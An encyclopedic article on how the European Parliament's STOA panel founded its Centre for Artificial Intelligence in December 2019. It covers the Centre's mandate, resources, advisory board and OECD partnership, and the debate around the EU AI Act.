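# The founding of the European Parliament's Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)

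## What is STOA, and what had it done on AI before the Centre?

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) was a body inside the European Parliament that produced studies and held public events on artificial intelligence (AI). The Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) created it by a decision of 19 December 2019. STOA's *AI Repository* (2021), a list of publications and events on AI, gives the Centre's purpose as intensifying STOA's activities on the subject, which implies that STOA was already working on AI.

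STOA is a panel of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that supplies the whole Parliament with scientific advice. The Parliament scrutinises and amends laws proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a growing share of these proposals concerns science or technology. Dick Holdsworth, then STOA's head of unit, explained in *STOA* that the panel was launched because Members who have to judge technical proposals need access to independent experts.

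The idea for STOA goes back to October 1985, when the Parliament adopted a report by the MEP Rolf Linkohr. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey by the network of European offices that assess technology for parliaments, quotes the report's central claim that the committees' needs could be met "only by an autonomous technology assessment office". The Parliament's Bureau, which runs its internal affairs, approved the idea in June 1986, and STOA started in March 1987 as an 18-month pilot. In September 1988 the Bureau made it permanent, on condition that it serve every standing committee. STOA is somewhat less autonomous than the report proposed, because it is part of the Parliament's own structure, MEPs direct it and Parliament officials staff it.

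According to STOA's *History and mission*, its formal mission under Article 1 of the STOA Rules is to give committees impartial studies of the possible effects of new technologies and the options for dealing with them. The Rules also require STOA to bring politicians and scientists together in public forums and to help EU member states build similar services for their own parliaments.

In 2015 the Panel grew from 15 MEPs representing six committees to 24 representing eight. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS, 2015), the Parliament's in-house research department, the two added committees were those on Culture and Education and on Legal Affairs. Kuljanic and Millar (2019) counted 25 members in October 2019. By January 2021 the Panel had 27 members, consisting of the Parliament's Vice-President responsible for STOA and 26 MEPs appointed by eleven committees, including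 those for industry and research, civil liberties, the environment and transport. Members serve renewable terms of two and a half years. Any MEP may attend the meetings, but only Panel members vote.

### From proposal to study

A STOA activity begins with a proposal, which any committee or MEP may submit. In 2015, MEPs submitted more than 40 proposals for new projects. The STOA Bureau, made up of the chair, two vice-chairs and the responsible Vice-President, prepares the Panel's meetings and usually recommends what to do with each proposal.

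The Panel then decides whether to accept a proposal, modify it, merge it with another or reject it. Under the Rules, as EPTA sets them out, the Panel considers the subject's relevance to the Parliament's work, its scientific interest, its strategic importance and fit with the Panel's priorities, and the scientific evidence that already exists on it. One or more Panel members oversee each approved project.

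The Scientific Foresight Unit, a group of officials within the EPRS, carries out the decision. Universities, institutes, consultancies and individual researchers do most of the projects under contract with the Parliament, according to EPTA's *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*. The unit writes some studies itself, such as the short briefing *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019), which warned MEPs that the term AI covers both self-replicating robots, which are speculation, and cancer-diagnosis tools, which already exist. When a project ends, and sometimes earlier, the experts present their results to the Panel and to interested committees.

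This elaborate procedure can be quick in practice. According to the minutes of the Panel's meeting of 15 November 2018 (STOA, 2018), the chair reported that the civil liberties committee (LIBE) and STOA had agreed to organise a workshop on AI together, then gave the floor to Michał Boni, who sat on the Panel for LIBE. Nobody objected, and the chair deemed the cooperation approved, with the date and programme to come back to the Panel later. The attendance list has three Panel members on it. A "decision of the STOA Panel", a phrase also used in connection with the Centre, is therefore not necessarily the outcome of a debate or a counted vote.

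### Technology assessment and an example of it

Most of what STOA commissions is called technology assessment. In its annual report for 2021, STOA (2022) defined this as the study of how new technology affects society, and added that it should involve the people concerned and help the public and politicians form an opinion. So a technology assessment is supposed to describe the technology and set out choices that a legislator could make.

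The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) is an example of this for AI. STOA's chair, Eva Kaili, requested the study. Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham was its main author, with co-authors at Purdue, Oxford and the AI Now Institute, among others. UnBias' *Presentation of "a governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency"* (2018) describes their presentation to the Panel on 25 October 2018, about six months before the study was published.

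Koene and his co-authors asked how society should govern computer systems that make or shape decisions about people, for example in allocating health and social services. They worried that such a system could turn someone down and leave them unable to get an explanation or a correction. They examined which parts of a system could be made transparent, what tools were available for governing it, and the benefits and harms of using or not using those tools. Their study is a review of research in computer science, law and social science, and of government reports, industry standards and journalism.

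Much of the paper's argument depends on the difference between transparency and accountability. Transparency means insight into how a system performs. Accountability is the obligation of a person or organisation to answer for what the system does and to put right any failure. Transparency is a tool for accountability, but the paper presents it as harder to use than its advocates supposed. People who demand transparency may want to see different things: the data, the algorithm, the system's goals, its results, or whether somebody has paid to influence them. Publishing the source code often helps very little. When a system has learned its rules from data, even an expert who has the complete model may be unable to say why it reached a particular result, and publication may allow outsiders to reconstruct the personal data behind it. Showing how a system behaves, by testing how its outputs change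 with its inputs, is more feasible, but this typically requires the cooperation of the developer or operator.

Fairness raised a further difficulty. Journalists at ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and their report prompted a series of academic studies. One finding was that no system could be unbiased in its overall error rate, its false positives and its false negatives all at once, so someone has to make the hardly technical decision of which kind of fairness matters most.

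As for remedies already in place, the authors found that market pressure was mostly ineffective and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, would probably not suffice. They expected the first international technical standards to take between one and a half and four years. They offered four policy options:

- **Public awareness.** Schools and others would teach "algorithmic literacy", and standard short notices, rather like nutrition labels, would tell people when an algorithm had played a part in a decision. Journalists who investigate algorithms would get technical help, and whistleblowers legal protection.
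- **Impact assessments in the public sector.** Before using a system, an authority would publish its purpose, assess it for errors, bias and harm, and hear the public's objections. It would give outside researchers continuing access and repeat the exercise at intervals. Citizens could challenge a failure to fix the problems they had raised.
- **Oversight and liability in the private sector.** High-impact uses might face the same assessments. For low-risk uses, a firm could accept greater legal liability in exchange for lighter transparency duties. A specialised regulator would decide how much scrutiny each kind of system needed.
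- **Global coordination.** States might set up a new international body, possibly within a UN agency, to align national rules.

The study carries a disclaimer that its authors' views are not an official position of the Parliament. A companion study by the French research institute Inria dealt with the technical side of the same question. According to the summary in *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?* (Kritikos, 2019), the Inria researchers also ranked accountability above transparency and wanted supervisory authorities to have the right to inspect source code and, where necessary, training data.

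### AI at STOA from 2016 to 2019

The earliest publication in STOA's own list of its AI work is a June 2016 study on "cyber-physical systems", meaning networked computers, robots and AI that act on the physical world. The Legal Affairs committee, which had recently joined the Panel, requested the study while its working group under the MEP Mady Delvaux was considering whether robots called for new rules of civil law. *How will robots change our lives?* (Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes how the study looked ahead as far as 2050. Researchers first surveyed technical trends in fields from farming to health care, then wrote scenarios to bring out possible concerns, and finally worked backwards from the scenarios to the laws that might need changing. One question, for example, was who is responsible if a driverless car has an accident with a child on board.

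EPTA's survey notes that STOA's influence is hard to measure because legislation seldom quotes studies, but the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, cites this study in its opening lines. The Scientific Foresight Unit helped to draw up the charter on robotics annexed to the resolution, which contains a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees and model licences for designers and users. In the same resolution, MEPs asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI, with its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts, to advise public authorities across the EU. A resolution of this kind is a request to the Commission and does not make law. The European Science-Media Hub, STOA's project for journalists and scientists, recalled the request in a November 2019 video, *Do we need an ethical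 charter or European agency for Artificial intelligence?* The proposed agency would have been much more than a centre under a parliamentary panel, so C4AI should not be read as the fulfilment of that request.

STOA also gave room to more speculative questions. At a workshop on 19 October 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that human life was getting better in general, and four speakers then debated whether such optimism should extend to AI. They disagreed widely, as Boucher and Lawrie (2017), in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, reported. The computer scientist Peter Bentley held that AI would never have the general intelligence to threaten humanity. Olle Häggström, a statistician, replied in effect that even a small chance of disaster deserves serious attention when the stakes are so high. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, wanted thought about how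 to steer the technology, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for international cooperation and a global code of ethics. Their essays came out the following March under the title *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*

The workshop that the Panel had approved in November 2018 took place on 20 March 2019. By then the EU had a Commission strategy on AI, draft ethics guidelines from the Commission's expert group and a new Parliament resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics, none of them binding on companies. Kritikos (2019), in *Is artificial intelligence a human rights issue?*, set out the workshop's question, which was whether these were enough or the EU needed law. The speakers favoured law. According to Kritikos (2019), in *Does artificial intelligence threaten human rights?*, they agreed that AI posed new risks to human rights and that there was not yet an established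 method for tracking them. Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch described flaws in the facial recognition used by British police, which could mislead officers especially about women and minorities, and said that no decision affecting human rights should be purely automated. The barrister Can Yeginsu raised the possibility of an AI ombudsman for individual complaints. Most of the speakers came from rights groups, universities and international bodies, and only one from a technology company, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the industry would have accepted.

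STOA's list of its own publications on AI from before the Centre's founding has twelve entries, seven of them from March 2019, shortly before that year's European elections. The count is somewhat generous, because the list, which STOA drew up in January 2021 under the Centre's name, includes a study of political campaigning and polarisation in which AI is at most one of the topics. AI was also only one of many subjects that STOA covered. EANpages' *Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) Panel* outlines the eight projects that STOA completed in 2018, which covered topics such as 3D bio-printing, e-democracy and transport finance. None had AI as its declared subject.

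But by the autumn of 2019 AI was an established interest of STOA's, with studies under way. One was on an ethical framework for AI, and the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe had presented its first results at the March workshop. Another, on automation and the future of work, started in September and was not published until January 2021. The newly appointed Panel first met on 24 October 2019 and put its priorities for the next five years on the agenda for 28 November, three weeks before it decided to create the Centre.

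## When and why was the Centre founded?

The STOA Panel created the Centre on 19 December 2019, and its chair, Eva Kaili, announced it at a workshop in Brussels on 29 January 2020. STOA announced it again in a blog post on 26 November 2020. STOA's writers have since given different dates for the founding, depending on which of these events they had in mind.

### The decision of 19 December 2019

The Panel was eight weeks old when it took the decision. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Meet the new Members of the STOA Panel* (2019), its members had elected Kaili as chair and Christian Ehler and Ivars Ijabs as vice-chairs on 24 October. Kuljanic and Millar quote Ehler's prediction that STOA would become "an even more crucial instrument" in the Parliament in the new term.

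STOA's *AI Repository* of January 2021 gives the date most clearly, stating that the Centre "was established by decision of the STOA Panel on 19 December 2019". This fits the Parliament's calendar. The Panel regularly meets during the plenary sessions in Strasbourg, and that month's session ran from 16 to 19 December, according to *Opening*, a notice about the plenary from PubAffairs Bruxelles.

Searches have not found the minutes of this meeting, but they probably exist, because the Panel routinely kept minutes. The November 2018 minutes record the approval of the previous meeting's minutes and note that the meeting was being streamed online (STOA, 2018). Without the December minutes, it is impossible to tell who proposed the Centre or whether anybody objected.

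### The workshop of 29 January 2020

The workshop, "The future of artificial intelligence for Europe", was STOA's first event of the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. The main account, *Artificial intelligence made in Europe* (Kritikos, 2020), reports a full house of MEPs, Commission leaders, academics and representatives of international organisations. Kritikos worked for STOA, so his praise for the event counts for little, but he set out the speakers' arguments in some detail.

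Kaili opened and moderated the workshop. She described the development of AI as a battlefield between supporters of regulating its uses across borders and supporters of digital protectionism and local solutions. She then asked how Europe could achieve digital sovereignty without protectionism. Digital sovereignty usually means that Europe controls its own data and technology instead of depending on foreign companies. She was presumably worried that pursuing this aim could easily lead to shutting those companies out.

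Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for digital policy, gave the keynote speech just after the Commission had announced its work programme for 2020, which included several legislative initiatives on AI. She said that Europe needed two "ecosystems", one of trust and one of excellence, to benefit from AI while protecting its freedoms. She favoured caution in regulating high-risk uses, especially in health care and transport, and wanted more openness about what AI systems can and cannot do.

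MEPs questioned her about data ownership, privacy, cybersecurity and how the EU could attract talent. She replied that AI was a race, but that what mattered was both how well Europe served its citizens and where it stood geopolitically. She also called for a common European framework for data ethics, and for common data spaces for sharing data across the EU.

Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, compared AI to a "beast we need to tame". He wanted flexible, proportionate rules based on an assessment of risk. He also argued that the people who create value should be the ones who profit from it, and called for the EU to reconsider its open data policies for AI. Anthony Gooch, director of public affairs and communications at the OECD, said that how people use a technology matters more than the technology itself. He thought that because AI would affect everybody,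 the work of building ethical principles into it should be transparent and open to all.

In her closing remarks, Kaili argued for enforceable, principle-based regulation that protected privacy, fundamental rights and democracy. She wanted it to include positive obligations, which would help build transparency and explainability into AI from the start. She also wanted the EU to check whether its existing laws and ethical rules were adequate for AI. She said Europe had a unique opportunity to shape the direction of AI, at least on its social and ethical side. Her answer to her opening question seems to have been that Europe should seek influence by writing good rules.

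She then announced that the event marked the founding of a specialised AI centre under STOA's responsibility. According to Kritikos, she said the Centre would coordinate efforts on AI, set global standards, give the public a space to debate how AI should be developed and used, and provide expertise on what AI could do and on its ethical, legal and social implications.

Setting global standards was well beyond the powers of a body under an advisory panel. A year later, STOA wrote more modestly in the *AI Repository* that the EU seeks to influence global standards and that the Centre aims to improve the related discussion and policy-making. Kritikos may have compressed what Kaili said, so the difference is not good evidence that STOA changed its plans.

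### The second announcement

For much of 2020, the Centre seldom appeared in STOA's publications. In July, *Artificial intelligence is revolutionising our future* (Kuljanic and Lipp, 2020) gave an overview of STOA's work on AI and reported more than 20 publications in two years. It listed the January workshop among the events but did not mention the Centre, which Kaili had announced there.

The pandemic may be part of the explanation. In its annual report for 2021, STOA referred to the "general disruption" of the previous year. But STOA still published four studies on AI between March and June 2020, so the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation. The studies are weak evidence that the Centre was already at work, since STOA had been commissioning such studies for years.

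On 16 and 17 November, STOA co-hosted the Athens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law, an online conference with more than 700 attendees. *Digital revolution and legal evolution* (Kritikos, 2021) gives the "recent launch" of STOA's "new" Centre as one of the reasons for co-hosting it.

On 26 November the EPRS blog published "STOA establishes a centre of dialogue and expertise on AI". A search for this title does not find the post, so the evidence for it is a link in STOA's annual report for 2021. The link's web address contains the date and the title. The title is in the present tense, although the Panel had made its decision eleven months earlier.

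Three weeks after the post, García Higuera (2020), in *STOA and the OECD Global Parliamentary Network join forces*, quoted Kaili as saying "at the time" that the Centre would be "instrumental in promoting public trust, transparency and reflection" on the future of AI. He did not say when this was. Kritikos did not report these words from the January workshop, so Kaili may have supplied them for the November post, but this is a guess.

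The most likely explanation for the second announcement is that the Centre existed formally but did little until the autumn of 2020, and that the post marked the start of its public activity. This is also an inference, as STOA has not explained the gap.

### The conflicting dates

The Centre's founding date is 19 December 2019, because that is when the Panel, which decides what STOA does, decided to create it. In the chapter on the Centre in its annual report for 2021, STOA also writes that it "launched" the Centre on that day. EPTA's *European Parliament*, the entry for STOA on the technology assessment network's website, likewise puts the launch in 2019. "Launched" is a little misleading, since Kaili publicly announced the Centre almost six weeks later.

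*STOA releases its second series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (Lekaviciute, 2022) gives the other date in STOA's texts, referring to the Centre's "foundation in early 2020", which fits the January workshop. The rest of its description of the Centre is almost word for word the same as the one in *New STOA series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2021), which gives no date. Lekaviciute or an editor seems to have added a rough date to a stock paragraph, so it should not outweigh STOA's exact date.

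*Partnership on AI between STOA and OECD's Global Parliamentary Network*, an item from the European chemical societies' association EuChemS, also dates the Panel's launch of the Centre to 2020. This could refer to either of the two announcements.

The phrase "recently created" is more confusing. Kaili used it in her preamble to the annual report for 2021, which the Panel approved on 7 July 2022, more than two and a half years after the decision. The report's summary also calls the Centre "new", but describes it as having "continued its activities in 2021", which implies that it was founded before that year. Both descriptions are loose, and the report's chapter on the Centre gives the exact date.

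The Centre was operating in both 2021 and 2022. STOA called 2021 "a busy year" for the Centre, which, among other things, helped MEPs keep track of the AI Act, the EU regulation the Commission proposed that April. STOA published an updated edition of the *AI Repository* in February 2022, and the podcasts presented by Lekaviciute followed in October.

### Why the Panel wanted a centre

STOA said it founded the Centre to intensify its work on AI. García Higuera added that it would do so in cooperation with "prestigious organisations at European and global level". This does not really explain why STOA needed a centre, since the Panel could have commissioned more studies without one. Kaili's announcement comes closer to explaining it, because it mentions coordinating work and hosting a continuing public debate, which separate studies would not do.

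STOA had done something similar in 2017, when it launched the European Science-Media Hub with its own name and task. The Panel may have had the Hub in mind when it created the Centre, though STOA has not mentioned it as a model.

The idea for the Centre may well have come out of the Panel's discussion of its priorities for the 2019–2024 term, which it was due to hold shortly before it created the Centre. The Panel settled on three themes: AI and other disruptive technologies, the European Green Deal, and quality of life. AI's place among these priorities cannot fully explain the Centre's creation, since the annual report for 2021 has a chapter on the Centre but none on an equivalent body for either of the other themes.

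One difference was the amount of AI legislation that MEPs expected. Kuljanic and Lipp pointed to the number of AI files already in progress at the Parliament as a sign of how much activity was coming. In September 2020, another EPRS unit published assessments on two of these subjects, an EU framework for the ethics of AI and civil liability for damage caused by AI. Kaili came close to giving help with this work as a reason for founding the Centre when she said that it would "aspire to assist EU policy-makers in their legislative work".

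The Commission's plans probably mattered too, though this is an inference. On 19 February 2020, exactly two months after the Panel's decision, the Commission published its White Paper on AI. The European Commission's *Shaping Europe's digital future*, which announced the White Paper and a data strategy, refers to "policy options" and "first steps". The Commission didn't propose a law, the AI Act, until 14 months after the White Paper. Kritikos's description of the White Paper as the Commission's "legislative plans" is therefore too strong if it suggests a draft law.

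The Panel made its decision before the Commission published the White Paper, so the White Paper cannot have prompted it, but the Panel had good reason to expect something of the kind. *A European approach to Artificial Intelligence?*, a notice by the think tank Bruegel of a private discussion with Vestager, records that she had the task of preparing an AI strategy within her first 100 days. The Panel created the Centre in the third week of the new Commission's term, which began on 1 December 2019.

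One can reasonably infer that the Panel wanted the Parliament to have its own source of advice by the time the Commission's proposals arrived. Kaili announced the Centre at an event where Vestager was the main speaker, which supports this inference. However, STOA had been working on AI since 2016 and was making it a priority anyway, and it does not give the White Paper as a reason in any of its accounts of the founding. The Commission's timetable may have affected when the Panel acted more than whether it did.

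The EU's wish to influence global standards is better documented, because STOA includes it in its description of the Centre. Kaili said at the Athens Roundtable that Europe should lead the way with a legal framework for AI similar to the GDPR and with commonly agreed ways of measuring whether AI is ethical. The GDPR was a natural model because many companies outside Europe have to follow it when they handle Europeans' data.

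Other speakers at the Roundtable emphasised cooperation more. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, recommended that the EU work closely with organisations like UNESCO to specify its ethical principles. Representatives of major international organisations wanted closer ties between the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe. A centre with its own name may have made STOA a more visible partner for these organisations. STOA has not stated this as a motive, though it would fit García Higuera's remark about "prestigious organisations".

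## What was the Centre meant to do, and with what resources?

The closest thing to a mandate for the Centre is a paragraph on the last page of the *AI Repository*, which STOA issued in January 2021. The Panel may have agreed on a different text when it made its decision in December 2019, but STOA seems to have settled on this wording afterwards, since Boucher repeated most of it in June 2021 and Lekaviciute did so in October 2022.

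### The written mandate

The paragraph gives the Centre three tasks: to produce studies, organise public events, and act as a platform where people inside and outside the Parliament can discuss AI and exchange information. Through these it was to provide expertise on what AI can and cannot do, and on its ethical, legal, economic and societal implications. The Centre was to work within STOA and on the basis of the Panel's decisions, so it had no power to set its own programme.

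STOA already did the first two tasks, so only the platform added much. It was also the vaguest of the tasks, and in practice it seems to have meant a web page, a board of outside advisers and a partnership with the OECD.

The mandate is narrower than what Kaili had promised at the launch workshop. She had said the Centre would set global standards and coordinate efforts on AI. Under the mandate, the Centre helps the EU to influence those standards, and the EU coordinates the efforts. However, STOA added economic implications to the ethical, legal and societal ones that Kritikos had listed in his account of the workshop.

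"Setting global standards" was a popular phrase among MEPs. Axel Voss, who drafted the Parliament's main report on AI, used it in the plenary debate of May 2022, according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022). He was talking about the EU as a whole, and Kaili may have meant much the same.

### The Centre and the AIDA committee

Voss wrote his report for the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which is easy to confuse with the Centre. The whole Parliament voted to set up AIDA in 2020, by 574 votes to 41 with 72 abstentions, according to Parltrack's *Setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age*. In contrast, the Panel alone decided to create the Centre.

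AIDA had 33 members and an initial term of 12 months. It was to analyse how AI would affect the EU economy, from health and farming to defence, study the difficulties of deploying AI and the strategies of countries outside the EU, and then propose common EU objectives for the medium and long term. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* quotes the chair, Dragoș Tudorache, as wanting the committee to look at "AI diplomacy" and a long-term strategy as well as regulation. The committee's subject matter overlapped a good deal with the Centre's.

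The Centre did not have AIDA's powers. AIDA could adopt a report and put it to a vote of the whole Parliament. Its members approved Voss's draft on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to two, with six abstentions (Agence Europe, *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss' report adopted in European Parliament committee*). The report contained a motion for a resolution (Pingen, 2022, *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*), which the plenary adopted on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (European Parliament, 2022) thus became the Parliament's position. A study from the Centre could not become the Parliament's position, since STOA's publications carry a disclaimer that they do not represent an official position.

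Like the Centre's work, AIDA's resolution was not law. Several parliamentary officials warned Euractiv against exaggerating its connection with the AI Act, because reports that the Parliament writes on its own initiative only send a political message. The Centre's weaker position also had an advantage, because an expert working for STOA could reach conclusions that most MEPs disliked, whereas AIDA needed a majority for its conclusions.

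STOA treated AIDA as one of the main audiences for its work, and in 2021 it marked most of its projects on AI and digital technology as relevant to the committee. A broken link in the January 2021 repository points to an internal folder called "STOA-AIDA-tmp". Officials may have compiled the repository for AIDA, which had started work the previous September, but the folder name is only weak evidence of this.

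### Money and staff

The best evidence on the Centre's resources is STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022), although its accounts don't list the Centre separately. The Parliament allowed STOA as a whole up to €650,000 for outside expertise in 2021. STOA committed €428,120 (66%) to 17 projects, workshops, reviews of studies and cooperation with international partners.

Fifteen of the projects were direct contracts, which averaged slightly under €12,000 each and together made up 40.5% of the committed money. Another 18%, about €77,000, was for cooperation. That may include the OECD partnership, but STOA does not break the figure down. STOA left a third of its allowance uncommitted, so a shortage of money for studies probably wasn't what kept the Centre small. The pandemic may have contributed to the underspending by moving STOA's events online.

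The Scientific Foresight Unit's staff list for the end of 2021 is consistent with the accounts, as nobody on it had a post at the Centre. The unit had a head, six officials on its main list and five more at the European Science-Media Hub, besides assistants and trainees. The Hub had its own coordinator. Boucher, García Higuera and Kritikos, who wrote about the Centre's activities on the EPRS blog, belonged to the unit's general staff.

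The Centre was probably a programme run by the Scientific Foresight Unit, with no office of its own. EPTA calls the Hub "another project of the STOA Panel" straight after describing the Centre, which suggests that the Centre was also a project. STOA divides the unit into a secretariat, a foresight service and the Hub, and does not list the Centre.

One piece of evidence against this is that STOA, in the same annual report, calls the Hub and the Centre its "dedicated instruments", as though they were the same kind of thing. If they were, the Centre would probably have had a coordinator and staff too. The phrase more likely refers to their purposes than to how STOA organised them.

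However, this inference rests on a single year. Every annual report includes an account of the budget, according to STOA's *Annual reports*, the web page for the series, so the reports for other years could confirm or overturn it. The 2019 report would help least, since the Centre existed for less than two weeks of that year. A Korean summary of the 2022 report, KERC's *유럽의회 STOA(미래과학기술) 패널 2022 연례보고서 발간(5.26)*, covers STOA's publications and events and mentions no separate money or staff for the Centre. This is weak evidence, since a short summary would probably leave out such details.

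### What the Centre produced

The Centre's most distinctive products were reference tools. By the end of 2021 its web page had the repository of publications, a legislative overview of the Parliament's resolutions and other EU policy documents on AI, and a glossary of key terms. STOA also credits the Centre with helping MEPs keep track of the AI Act and other digital laws, including those on cybersecurity, data sharing and online platforms, but does not explain how it helped. The overview and glossary may have been most of that help.

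Studies are harder to attribute to the Centre. For its output in 2021, STOA refers readers to the annual report's chapter on "artificial intelligence and other disruptive technologies". All ten entries in the chapter are labelled as STOA projects, STOA workshops or both, and some, such as a study on the liability of online platforms, are only partly about AI. So there is no way to tell which studies were the Centre's and which were STOA's, and perhaps nobody at STOA drew the distinction.

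The January 2021 repository illustrates the problem, because it appeared under the Centre's name but its contents go back to 2016. The table sorts STOA's own publications in the repository, and the blog posts and events, by whether they came before or after the decision of 19 December 2019.

| Type of item | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full studies | 6 | 4 |
| Briefings and in-depth analyses | 4 | 0 |
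| Two-page "What if" notes | 2 | 9 |
| **All STOA publications** | **12** | **13** |
| Blog posts | 17 | 10 |
| Events | 8 | 3 |

Nearly half of the 25 STOA publications are therefore older than the Centre. The repository also lists 14 publications by other EPRS units, and 22 of the combined 39 predate the decision. STOA describes the repository as a collection of work by STOA and other EPRS services, so the list is not misleading, but its length is a poor measure of what the Centre achieved.

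Studies published after the Centre was set up were not necessarily its work either. According to its project record, STOA's *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy* (2020) began in April 2019, eight months before the Panel created the Centre. *Artificial intelligence: How does it work?* (2020) is probably the best candidate for a study by the Centre from 2020. STOA started work on it that March and published it in June. It surveys current and speculative AI techniques, their effects and a wide range of possible responses, which closely matches the expertise the mandate describes.

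The list does show some growth, from eight STOA publications in 2019 to 13 in 2020. But the number of full studies fell from five to four, and the whole increase came from the "What if" notes, each of which describes a technological trend, its possible effects and what legislators might do about it. Four of the nine notes from 2020 were about using AI against the coronavirus.

The next edition of the repository, from February 2022, added seven studies and one note by STOA. Their subjects included deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos), biometric identification, automation at work and the battlefield of 2040. The deepfakes study was particularly useful for legislation because it set out policy options for the AI Act and the Digital Services Act while both were before the Parliament. However, the two publications in the list that deal specifically with the AI Act, a briefing and an appraisal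 of the Commission's impact assessment, came from other EPRS units, so MEPs could follow the Act without relying on the Centre.

STOA published 14 studies in 2022, according to KERC's summary, and at least five of them were about AI or algorithms. Four covered AI in health care, the management of workers, data governance, and the quality of the datasets used in automated decisions. The fifth compared the duties that the draft AI Act placed on public authorities and private companies. STOA also held an event on public perspectives on AI that year.

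### The International Advisory Board

On 10 July 2020 the Panel decided to appoint an International Advisory Board (INAB) for the rest of the parliamentary term, and in October it agreed whom to invite. The Board had 31 members from universities, companies, international organisations, think tanks and civil society, with Kaili as chair. It was to focus on STOA's AI work, including the Centre. It first met online on 5 February 2021.

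The Board's second meeting, on 24 June 2021, was about the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two months earlier. Boucher and Pierer (2021) summarised the discussion in *STOA meets its International Advisory Board to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act*, without naming who said what. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban those with an unacceptable risk, impose requirements on high-risk ones before they could enter the market, and require openness about others, such as chatbots. Most uses would face no new restrictions. The Board's members broadly supported this approach but had several criticisms.

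Several members disliked the proposal's reliance on lists. The Commission had defined AI partly by a list of techniques, and high-risk uses partly by a list of applications. It could update both, but members feared that the law would always be catching up with the technology. They suggested using general criteria or principles instead. Some also thought, 17 months before the release of ChatGPT, that by concentrating on specific applications the Commission had missed a chance to deal with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for many tasks.

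There were doubts about the risk categories. A system that chooses what content to show people may do little harm each time, but it chooses so often that the harm can add up. Members also pointed out that AI can reinforce racial or gender discrimination outside the "critical" areas, such as employment and policing, that the high-risk rules focused on.

Much of the discussion was about enforcement. National authorities would enforce the law, and some members thought this could make it stricter in some countries than in others. They proposed that a group of technical experts advise the planned European AI Board. The Commission had already indicated that it intended to set up such a group.

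Members also disagreed somewhat about who should check that a system complies. Its provider understands it best but has an interest in passing it. Outside authorities have no such interest, but firms may be reluctant to share their data and algorithms with them. Some members saw independent auditors as the solution because they could test a system while keeping the firm's secrets. Others wanted a clearer division of duties between those who develop AI and those who use it, because they feared the proposal might otherwise discourage open-source developers.

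The last major concern was consumers. Some members regretted that the proposal gave people no way to complain or obtain a remedy. They also thought its ban on manipulation was too narrow because it covered only intentional manipulation. Opinions differed on whether to give more protection to vulnerable groups such as children, or to protect everyone equally on the ground that hardly anyone can make an informed choice about such complex systems.

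The Parliament and the Council later removed the list of techniques from the definition of AI and added rules on general-purpose models. Both changes fit the Board's advice, but many others had argued for them too, so the match does not show that the Board had any influence.

### The partnership with the OECD

The other outside link was with the OECD Global Parliamentary Network, through which legislators from many countries exchange experience. The Panel agreed to the partnership on 11 September 2020, and STOA announced it at an online meeting on 2 December. According to García Higuera, 120 members of parliaments and more than 100 parliamentary staff attended. The network had created a group on AI at the request of MPs who met in October 2019. Its formal partners were STOA and the EPRS rather than the Centre, although STOA reports on the partnership in its chapter about the Centre.

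The partners planned a "Legislative Observatory on AI" and several joint communication projects. The communication projects began with a video for the launch, followed by three podcasts in 2021: one on international cooperation, one on innovation and the role of citizens, and one on putting ethical principles into practice. The speakers included MEPs, OECD staff, academics such as Kate Crawford, and Lorena Jaume-Palasí, who sat on INAB.

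The second series followed in October 2022. Three episodes were available, on health care, the different rules for public and private users under the draft AI Act, and data governance. A fourth, on AI and the risks for democracy, had been announced. STOA published studies on the first three subjects that year, so the podcasts probably served partly to publicise its research.

It is less clear what happened to the observatory. STOA wrote that it had "completed a programme of activities" under the partnership in 2021, but it described only the podcasts, the joint event and the video. The legislative overview on the Centre's web page sounds like a small observatory, but it covered EU documents, which is much less than one might expect from a partnership with legislators from 42 countries.

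### Did MEPs use the Centre's work?

MEPs took part in the Centre's work. Panel members oversaw the studies and discussed the AI Act with the outside advisers. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, who spoke in the 2022 podcasts, was both a Panel member and a vice-chair of the internal market committee, which worked on the AI Act. The Parliament's security and defence subcommittee requested two of STOA's 2021 studies, one on hybrid threats and one on future warfare. The Centre's work could therefore reach the people writing the law in several ways.

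Evidence that it changed anything they wrote is much weaker. STOA says its 2021 events and publications on AI and other disruptive technologies made a "substantial contribution" to policy debates. The European Science-Media Hub's *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament's legislative term* (2024) goes further, crediting STOA with informing the Parliament's discussions on the AI Act and calling its work "fundamental" in preparing discussions on five other digital laws. The Hub is part of STOA, and its paper neither mentions the Centre nor gives an example of an amendment or a report that drew on a study.

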